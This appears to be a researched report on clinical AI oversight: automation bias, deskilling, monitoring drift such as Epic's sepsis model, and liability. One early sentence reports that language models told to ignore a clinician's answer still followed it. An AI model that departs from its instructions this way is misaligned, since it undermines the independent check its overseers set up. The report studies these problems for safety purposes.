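The evidence on accuracy slightly favours showing the AI's answer early. In a review of 52 studies, clinicians gained more when they looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they made their own judgement first, according to HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's answer first also took about a minute less per case. That difference was not statistically significant until the researchers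 excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, which increased it to 92 seconds.

Amoei and colleagues nonetheless recommend that clinicians record their own judgement first or in parallel. Seeing a good AI's answer early raises the average score because the AI is usually right, but it also makes the clinician less likely to notice when it is wrong. A hospital that wants the highest average might therefore show the AI's answer first, while one that relies on clinicians to catch the AI's rare, serious errors has reason to let them judge independently and accept a slightly lower average.

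Parallel judgement avoids the worst feature of the AI-second workflow with little extra work or delay, because the clinician works unaided in both and the model can analyse the case in the meantime. The only change is that the software withholds the clinician's answer until the model has finished. Telling the model to ignore the clinician's answer is a poor substitute, since the models in both studies had similar instructions and still followed the clinician.

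In breast screening, ScreenTrustCAD tested having a radiologist and an AI read mammograms independently, and the pair did slightly better than two radiologists. MASAI did not test independent reading, because its radiologists saw the AI's findings.

When the clinician and the model disagree, Amoei and colleagues would send the case to a second clinician who had seen neither answer. In their example, at least 140 of the 1,000 cases would need this second review. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 23 hours, compared with 167 hours for a second clinician to assess every case. If the second clinician settled three-quarters of the disputed cases correctly, 35 errors would remain. Adding the 15 cases that the first clinician and the model both got wrong gives 50 errors, compared with 75 for the model alone.

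The real workload would probably be larger. A mammogram leads to a decision to recall or not, so a disagreement is obvious, but a doctor and a model can write different lists of diagnoses that are both reasonable. Somebody would have to decide which differences matter. However, referral could catch some cases that both get wrong, because they may be wrong in different ways.

A clinician and an AI can also divide the cases instead of both assessing every one. Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher, proposed this in a talk described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. In a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, his team's AI beat 78% of them on AUROC. Showing them its results did not improve their average accuracy, however, because they gave its output too little weight. The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was unsure, and its advice did harm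 when it was uncertain. Rajpurkar would let the AI read the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to radiologists, who would see its advice only when they were unsure.

This could save more time than any of the four arrangements in the table, since no clinician would read the cases assigned to the AI. But no clinician would catch the AI's mistakes on those cases either, so their accuracy would depend on the AI being right when it is confident. Xu and colleagues found that an AI can be about as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. A hospital would have to test how reliable the AI's confidence is on the hospital's own X-rays before letting it decide which ones a radiologist sees.

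## How often do clinicians catch an AI's mistakes?

Clinicians often accept an AI's wrong advice. In two recent experiments, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one about a third of the time. In another, radiologists using a commercial system missed many cancers that they had found without it. AI errors are much more common in these experiments than in ordinary practice, so the results show how people respond to a mistake but not how many patients are harmed.

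Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. It can lead a clinician to follow a wrong suggestion, or to overlook something because the machine didn't flag it.

### Adopting correct advice and resisting wrong advice

Average accuracy can rise even if clinicians catch few of an AI's errors, because most of its advice is right. Two separate rates give a clearer picture:

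- Adoption of correct advice. Of the cases where the clinician is wrong and the AI is right, this is the share in which the clinician switches to the AI's answer.
- Resistance to wrong advice. Of the cases where the clinician is right and the AI is wrong, this is the share in which the clinician keeps their own answer.

A clinician who always obeys the AI scores 100% on adoption and 0% on resistance, and one who ignores it scores the reverse.

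*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates among physicians using CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and displays the passages it relied on. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in total. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer.

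Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The paper's counts imply this breakdown of their first answers:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 | 521 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 | 215 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

The physicians adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where only CORA was right, and kept their own in 31 of the 48 where only they were right:

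adoption of correct advice = 110 / 171 = 64.3%

resistance to wrong advice = 31 / 48 = 64.6%

They switched 64% of the time when CORA was right and 35% of the time when it was wrong, which shows some ability to tell the difference. Accuracy rose as much as it did because switching would have helped in 171 cases and hurt in only 48. With a less accurate system, the same switching rates would produce a smaller gain, or even a loss.

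In 17 of the 23 new errors, the physicians followed wrong advice from CORA. In the other six, CORA had agreed with the physician's correct first answer, so the physicians must have changed their answers for some other reason. They would have scored 87.5% by always taking CORA's answer, and 94.0% by choosing the correct answer whenever either their first answer or CORA's was right.

### When a citation seems to support the answer

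The physicians' resistance depended heavily on whether they thought CORA's passages supported its answer.

| Physician's view of the passages | Adopted correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a passage seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians largely stopped distinguishing good advice from bad, switching to its answer 77% of the time when it was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong.

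Trusting the passages was reasonable, because CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physician raters thought the passages supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But a passage can be relevant without answering the question. For example, a passage recommending doxycycline for rosacea may seem to support prescribing it to a pregnant woman with rosacea, although doctors usually avoid the drug in pregnancy.

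The figures for resistance are imprecise because they come from only 48 decisions. They also don't prove that the citations caused the physicians to give in. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already convinced by it may have rated them more generously. Nobody saw the answers without citations for comparison. Chanda and colleagues suggest an experiment that varies the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately.

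### Wrong suggestions about images

In an earlier experiment on mammograms, radiologists seemed to follow wrong advice even more often. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each one. Its suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

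| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI was simulated, and its 30% error rate on the main set was far higher than a hospital would accept. The radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. Diagnostic Imaging also reports that the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI. Some would have rated the 12 mammograms wrongly anyway, and correct suggestions probably raised the scores on the others. The fall from 80% to 20% is therefore the difference between good and bad advice. If the good advice helped at all, the harm from bad advice compared with no advice must be smaller.

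A 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, did include unaided reading. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers moved 30% of a real AI's suggestions by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding. When they saw it after their own first reading, they changed a correct reading to match it in 33.9% of cases, close to the 35% in the dermatology experiment. An error of one category is harder to spot than a larger one.

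Experience helps clinicians catch an AI's mistakes, but how much it helps varies between studies. In Pesapane's experiment, the least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in 41.7% of cases when they saw it first, and the most experienced in 30.0%, though each group had only two people. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* found a sharper difference when nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without the marks and 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable either way.

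People may respond to bad advice similarly whether it comes from an AI or a person. Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A hospital that replaced its AI with a human adviser would therefore still need people to question the advice.

Evidence from real care is scarcer. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites research on electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. These errors arose naturally, so the result is good evidence that clinicians also over-rely on software outside experiments.

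### Cancers that the AI did not flag

An AI can also mislead a radiologist by leaving a cancer unmarked. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had 10 readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assess 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial system, while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that Lunit had missed.

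Median sensitivity on those 14 cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about 10 cancers found to five or six. Readers also fixated on points in these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This is consistent with a less careful search, but such a small change can't easily explain all the missed cancers. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and judged it harmless because the AI hadn't marked it.

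False alarms had the opposite effect to the one in the aneurysm experiment. On 14 mammograms of healthy breasts that Lunit had marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the AI. This may be partly because low scores reassured the readers. Lunit scores each mark out of 100 and shows those that score 10 or more. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the 10 readers wanted to recall the woman when they read it unaided, but only two did with the AI.

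AI can make radiologists worse at finding the cancers it misses and still help them find more cancers in total. In the MASAI trial, sensitivity was higher with AI support, even counting any cancers missed in this way. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) also found a higher average AUC with AI in an eye-tracking study of 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer.

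### Physicians trained to use AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received its normal advice, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

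| | Normal advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−8.3 to −19.7) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−10.0 to −26.6) |

NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the errors probably hurt the performance of those who read them more than these averages suggest.

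The physicians in this trial still lost 14 points from bad advice after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show how much the training helped, because every physician had received it. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points from the same errors, the training prevented a loss of 11 points, but if they would also have lost 14, it prevented none. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomise physicians to training or no training, as well as to good or bad advice.

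The study also compared flawed advice with good advice instead of no advice, as with the mammograms. ChatGPT's normal advice may have raised the first group's score. If so, physicians given the flawed advice might have done only a little worse than they would have alone. A third group without ChatGPT would have shown whether this was the case.

### Deskilling

A clinician needs to be able to do a task without AI to catch the AI's mistakes. Regular use of AI could weaken that ability, which is called deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with fewer later cancers.

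Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. The researchers compared roughly three months before its introduction with three months after.

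| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | Not available | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who grow used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

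With the AI on, the Polish doctors' detection rate was only 25.3% (last row of the table), lower than their earlier rate without it. In an earlier trial, the same software increased detection by about 20% in relative terms, which would have raised the Polish doctors' rate to about 34% if nothing else had changed. The doctors may have become less careful even with the AI on, or the patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find.

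The group of patients did change after Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers didn't know the reason for the examination in 37% of the unaided cases, so they could adjust for it only partly. The extra work may also have made doctors hurry, and the data did not include how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier results were partly luck. On average, doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy).

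A Norwegian trial found no deskilling after doctors used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The inexperienced group improved significantly while using AI, but the gain did not clearly last.

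The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI before the final measurements, whereas the Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling could disappear once doctors stop using AI. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on AI enough to lose any skill, since they found no more growths with it than without it.

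A Japanese study fits the temporary explanation less well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors at one centre for three years while half of its examination rooms had AI. As in Poland, the doctors worked with and without AI during the same period, but their unaided detection did not decline. However, they may have improved through ordinary practice over the three years, which could have hidden some decline.

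On balance, the evidence that AI causes deskilling in colonoscopy is weak, and none of these studies randomised doctors to use AI or not. But the Norwegian results for experienced doctors do not rule out a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Trainees could be at greater risk, because a doctor who always works with AI may never develop the skill.

### Do explanations help?

Developers often propose having an AI explain its advice so that clinicians can check it. In Pesapane's experiment, the radiologists also read the mammograms with heatmaps, coloured overlays showing which areas most influenced the AI. With the heatmaps, they followed wrong advice about half as often, in 17.8% of cases instead of 36.1% when the advice came first, and in 17.2% instead of 33.9% when it came second.

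The heatmaps may not account for all of the improvement. The radiologists always read the mammograms unaided first, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps. By the last round they had seen the same images twice and had already had one chance to notice that the AI made mistakes. The gap of at least a month between sessions would not stop them from becoming warier of the AI in general. A fair test would randomise the order of the three readings.

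Other research has found the opposite effect. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which heatmaps made radiologists defer faster to both correct and incorrect diagnoses, and another in which even randomly chosen citations increased people's trust in an AI's answers. Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap shows which parts of an image the AI used but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

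An explanation, like an AI-written critique, helps most when it is easy to check. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a scan in seconds, but someone reading a plausible passage about a treatment may need to know the answer already to notice what it leaves out.

### Showing the AI's uncertainty

The strongest evidence for any remedy comes from a randomised trial of warnings about uncertainty. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, including deliberate errors in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a rating with a red, amber or green light for each case. The rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than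 those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is a useful gain, but it may be smaller in practice. Other models can probably spot an error inserted by a researcher more easily than one a model makes naturally, because language models tend to make similar mistakes. If all three share ChatGPT's mistake, the light could be green even though the advice is wrong. The AI was also wrong in half the cases in the trial. In a clinic where it is wrong in one case in 20, a rating that wrongly casts doubt on good advice has many more chances to do harm. The trial's overall score combines the effects on good and bad advice, so a hospital would want to see how often physicians relied on each.

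A developer can also change what the AI displays. Because readers ignored many of Lunit's false marks but missed cancers it hadn't marked, Taib and colleagues recommend adjusting its thresholds. Lower thresholds would leave fewer cancers unmarked but add marks, which take time to check. Readers took a median of 25 seconds on mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more.

### Recording one's own judgement first

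Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's output. This keeps the first judgement independent, but it doesn't ensure the clinician will stick to it. All the physicians in the dermatology experiment recorded an answer first, and still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers. In Pesapane's experiment, participants followed wrong advice at almost the same rate whether it came before or after their first reading. In MASAI, radiologists first read each mammogram without the AI's marks, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, but the trial didn't test whether this helped.

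Recording the clinician's first answer is more clearly useful for measurement, because without it a hospital can't tell whether a clinician who agrees with the AI was persuaded or had reached the same conclusion alone. Pesapane also recommends writing a line whenever the radiologist and the AI disagree, so that after a year the department knows where its system tends to fail. Such a log would miss cancers that a radiologist overlooked because the AI hadn't flagged them, unless someone added them when they were found.

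### Planted test cases

Hospitals could directly measure how often clinicians resist wrong AI advice by planting cases where the advice is known to be wrong, as most of these experiments did. A screening clinic might slip old mammograms into a radiologist's normal work, using ones where its AI had missed a confirmed cancer. None of the studies here tested whether doing this regularly makes clinicians more alert. Sánchez proposes related checks, such as tracking how often clinicians overrule the AI and periodically testing them without it, but says these need validation too.

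The number of cases required is a practical obstacle. If a radiologist resists wrong advice 65% of the time, a clinic could measure that rate to within about 13 percentage points with 50 planted cases, or about 7 with 200. Pooling several radiologists' results would give a usable figure sooner but hide differences between them. The clinic would also have to keep the planted cases out of patients' records, and use few enough that radiologists don't start to distrust good advice.

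## Who notices when a clinical AI gets worse after it is installed?

Clinicians can spot an AI's individual mistakes, but they can't easily tell when it starts making more of them. A doctor sees only some of the system's cases, one at a time, and may not learn of a missed diagnosis for months. Sánchez points out that a clinician can recognise an obvious contradiction at the bedside, but a failure spread across many patients can go unnoticed in routine use. To find that kind of failure, somebody has to collect the results and compare them with what the hospital expected.

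### How long a decline takes to detect

Suppose a breast clinic screens 500 women a week and 6 in every 1,000 have cancer, or three a week. If the AI's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, it misses 0.9 cancers a week instead of 0.6. This is about one extra missed cancer every three weeks, spread across all the clinic's radiologists.

A statistician can work out how many cancers the clinic needs before it can tell such a fall from bad luck. If p₀ is the old sensitivity, which the clinic knows exactly, and p₁ is the new one:

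cancers needed = [ (1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall.

| Sensitivity falls from 80% to | Cancers needed | Weeks of screening |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36 | 12 |
| 70% | 137 | 46 |
| 75% | 528 | 176 |

The clinic would also have to wait for the missed cancers to be found. A radiologist who reads every mammogram will find some of them straight away. Without that reading, they appear as interval cancers, which the MASAI trial counted for up to two years. The clinic might then not have complete figures for those 46 weeks until almost three years after the fall began.

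Ten clinics that pooled their results would accumulate 137 cancer cases in under five weeks. But pooling can hide a local problem. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may stay accurate overall while it deteriorates at one hospital, on one generation of equipment or in one group of patients. If sensitivity at one of the ten clinics fell from 80% to 50%, the average would fall by only three percentage points.

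Some figures, such as the share of women the AI flags for recall, are available much sooner. In the GEMINI study, that share was 14.6%, up from 13.0% in older data. By the same formula, a clinic with 500 screens a week could detect a change of that size in about seven weeks, without knowing who had cancer. The change would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't show whether the AI had become less accurate. A fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% would by itself lead the AI to flag only 0.3 fewer women a week, far too small a change to notice.

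### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of monitoring involves sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment can save lives, so hospitals want early warning of it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from their record. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

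In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model had an AUROC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. It therefore missed two out of three patients with sepsis, and about seven out of eight patients it flagged didn't have sepsis. Earlier reports had put its accuracy higher.

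A single test can't show the unnoticed decline that Sánchez sees here, and the model may never have worked well at Michigan. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests causes that were present from the start. One is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards tells her little. The paper also mentions labels that did not come from clinical criteria and a limited ability to work at new hospitals.

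Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic also addressed the earlier problems with its method, and hospitals can fine-tune the model on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it.

Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, each of which had fine-tuned the new version. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The table shows the new version's results with the threshold set at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

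| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The thresholds show why each hospital needs its own test. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital, which would explain why it did best at Emory and MetroHealth.

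The last row makes the results look weaker. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count, so the researchers left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. At Michigan, the model caught 60% of the remaining 69.9% of cases, so it gave a usable warning in about 42% of all cases. A warning may matter less for the excluded patients, though, since they were already very ill when they arrived.

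The new version was also better at flagging cases before doctors acted. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site.

False alarms remain common. The model scores every patient every 15 minutes, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. The results also depend on whether researchers count patients or predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that many studies of such models count each patient once, as the figures in the table do. Wong and colleagues also counted each prediction separately, checking whether sepsis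 began within the next four hours. The AUROC then fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and the positive predictive value to between 2% and 4%. A patient-level count credits the model for a single high score at any time before sepsis begins. Nurses have to decide about each alert as it arrives, so counting each prediction is closer to their experience.

### Why accuracy changes

A model can become less accurate even if nobody alters it, which is called drift. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists several possible causes: changes in patients, clinical practice, devices, coding systems, the frequency of disease and the data that other systems supply. Drift from an ageing population would take years, but if a laboratory starts to report a blood test in different units and nobody updates the connection to the model, every score that uses the test could be wrong from that day.

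The COVID-19 pandemic changed several of these things at once. *From Algorithm to Bedside* calls it a natural experiment in which models built before the pandemic performed unpredictably. Many patients suddenly had fever and fast breathing from a virus that was absent from the models' training data.

A model can also look worse because the frequency of a disease has changed, even if it recognises the disease as well as before. For a sepsis model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, 31% of alerts are correct if 7% of patients develop sepsis, but only 11% are correct if 2% do. Sepsis rates at the four health systems ranged from about 2% to about 7%. A hospital that tracked only the share of correct alerts could therefore blame the model for a change in its patients.

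Accuracy also varies by chance. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* (2026) reports that one AI for diagnosing COVID-19 kept an AUROC of about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use, with values from 0.66 to 0.74 in different parts of that period. A hospital that looked only at the worst weeks might have decided the model was failing.

### When an alert changes the label

Monitoring is also harder when clinicians act on the predictions. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a patient is about to develop sepsis, and a doctor gives antibiotics early enough to prevent it. The record contains an alert but no sepsis, so the hospital counts the alert as a false alarm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls such treatments confounding medical interventions.

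An alert can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient showed signs of organ damage and a clinician had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert might lead a clinician to order the culture and give the antibiotics to a patient whose organ damage had another cause, and the alert would then count as correct.

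In the invented example below, 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment. The model flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100.

| Effect of the alerts | Recorded sepsis cases | Flagged cases among them | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 60% | 30% |
| Treatment prevents sepsis in 30 flagged patients | 70 | 30 | 43% | 15% |
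| 20 flagged patients without sepsis get cultures and antibiotics, and meet the definition | 120 | 80 | 67% | 40% |

The model is equally good in all three rows. If the hospital retrained it on the records in the second row, it would learn that some patients in danger were safe, because the records would not show the danger that treatment had removed.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts may have inflated their results. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals switched versions, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the original model. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because if alerts prevented 30 of 100 cases and added 30 false ones, the total would still be 100. The comparison between versions may also favour the new one, because only its alerts reached clinicians during the study, while the original ran in the background.

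Ansari and colleagues turn to causal inference, a family of statistical methods for estimating what would have happened without the treatment. These estimates depend on records of why each patient was treated, so if doctors respond to something they see at the bedside but don't write down, the correction will be incomplete.

### How many hospitals check?

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) describes an unnamed review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live".

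The count doesn't show that oversight was absent. Researchers whose study ended soon after launch would have had little reason to describe later oversight, and a hospital may have had arrangements that they didn't mention. The lack of reporting is still a problem for anyone trying to learn from these projects.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* reports that, in a national sample of American hospitals in 2024, 58.1% monitored AI after installing it and 47.4% did not evaluate its accuracy. The review also says that most of the hospitals that monitored AI had no continuous detection of drift, but this claim needs checking against the original survey because the review mistakenly calls 47.4% a majority. "Monitoring" could mean anything from a daily dashboard to an annual meeting.

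Planning before launch is often weak as well. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* scored two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service against a checklist. When the systems went live, data governance and procurement were relatively complete, but local testing, staff readiness and the rules for monitoring and stopping them were less so. Only about 9% of the healthcare AI models approved by the US FDA included plans for surveillance after deployment, according to research cited in *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*.

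Hospitals that want to monitor clinical AI better have little evidence or guidance on how to do it. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 sources on the subject. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, another third were simulations, and the only guideline had limited advice on which measures or statistical methods to use.

### Checking samples and logging overrides

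Experts can check a clinical AI with little effort by reviewing a sample of its work. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that clinicians who use AI to write up their consultations should write their own brief version of about 1 note in 20 before they look at the AI's. A doctor with 100 consultations a week would compare five notes. If the AI left something important out of 10% of notes, she would find an example every two weeks on average, compared with every 20 weeks if it did so in 1% of notes.

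Random samples are nearly useless for finding rare errors. In PRAIM, radiologists found cancer in only about one in 7,700 of the mammograms that the AI tagged normal. A clinic that rechecked 25 such mammograms a week would find a missed cancer about once every six years. The clinic would do better to review the earlier mammograms of every woman who was later diagnosed with cancer.

Hospitals can also log how often clinicians override the AI. *Healthcare AI governance needs post launch control* recommends combining these records to look for patterns, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* includes overrides in its proposed monitoring scheme. A log gives results within days and costs little once the software collects data on overrides.

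An override rate is hard to interpret without checking some of the cases. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, clinical officers fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts that experts reviewed, although the experts approved of the advice in most of them. Anyone looking only at the overrides would have thought the tool was failing. A low rate can mislead just as easily, because clinicians who have stopped questioning an AI will rarely override it, however bad its advice becomes. A sudden change in the rate is more informative than its level, particularly if it follows a software update.

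### Testing updates and switching systems off

A hospital can test an update silently by running the new version on current patients without showing clinicians the results. This reveals missing data and unexpected scores before they affect anyone's care. The new version's predictions can't change patients' outcomes, although alerts from the version in use still can. Wong and colleagues would ideally have run both sepsis models silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. Silent testing seems to be uncommon in research too. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* (2026), an editorial introducing a collection of articles, notes that most of them did not reach silent testing or a prospective trial.

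Tests are of little use if nobody can act on the results, as when the hospital in GEMINI couldn't adopt the vendor's new thresholds. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses the Epic model as an example of an "accountability vacuum", in which responsibility for monitoring and correcting a system is not clearly assigned or doesn't work in practice. *Healthcare AI governance needs post launch control* recommends that each tool have a named owner whom clinicians know how to reach. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that the hospital should be able to suspend a system or return to an earlier version.

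These are sensible recommendations, but neither source tests whether they prevent harm. The owner would also need a rule, ideally written before launch, for when to act. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, gives an example in which the hospital reviews a model every quarter and revalidates it if the AUROC drops below 0.72 or the frequency of the disease shifts by more than 10%. Quarterly review would suit the breast clinic less well, because it would have only 39 cancers per quarter and so roughly a one in three chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%.

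Manufacturers have to be able to fix the problems that hospitals find. The FDA's predetermined change control plans could shorten the wait for corrections they cover, such as retraining on newer data. *From scanner to scalpel* explains that a plan also sets out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce each change. But a plan doesn't make anyone look for drift, and manufacturers can't anticipate every local change in patients or equipment when they write one.

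Some hospitals also keep using an old model after a better version is released. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model, three years after Epic released the second and four years after the Michigan test.

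## Who is legally answerable when an AI-assisted decision harms a patient?

In Tanner's *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says that in most US states the health care provider is liable if careless treatment harms a patient, even if the provider used an AI tool. Doctors' organisations want developers and hospitals to carry more of the risk, and a European law that takes effect this month will make developers easier to sue.

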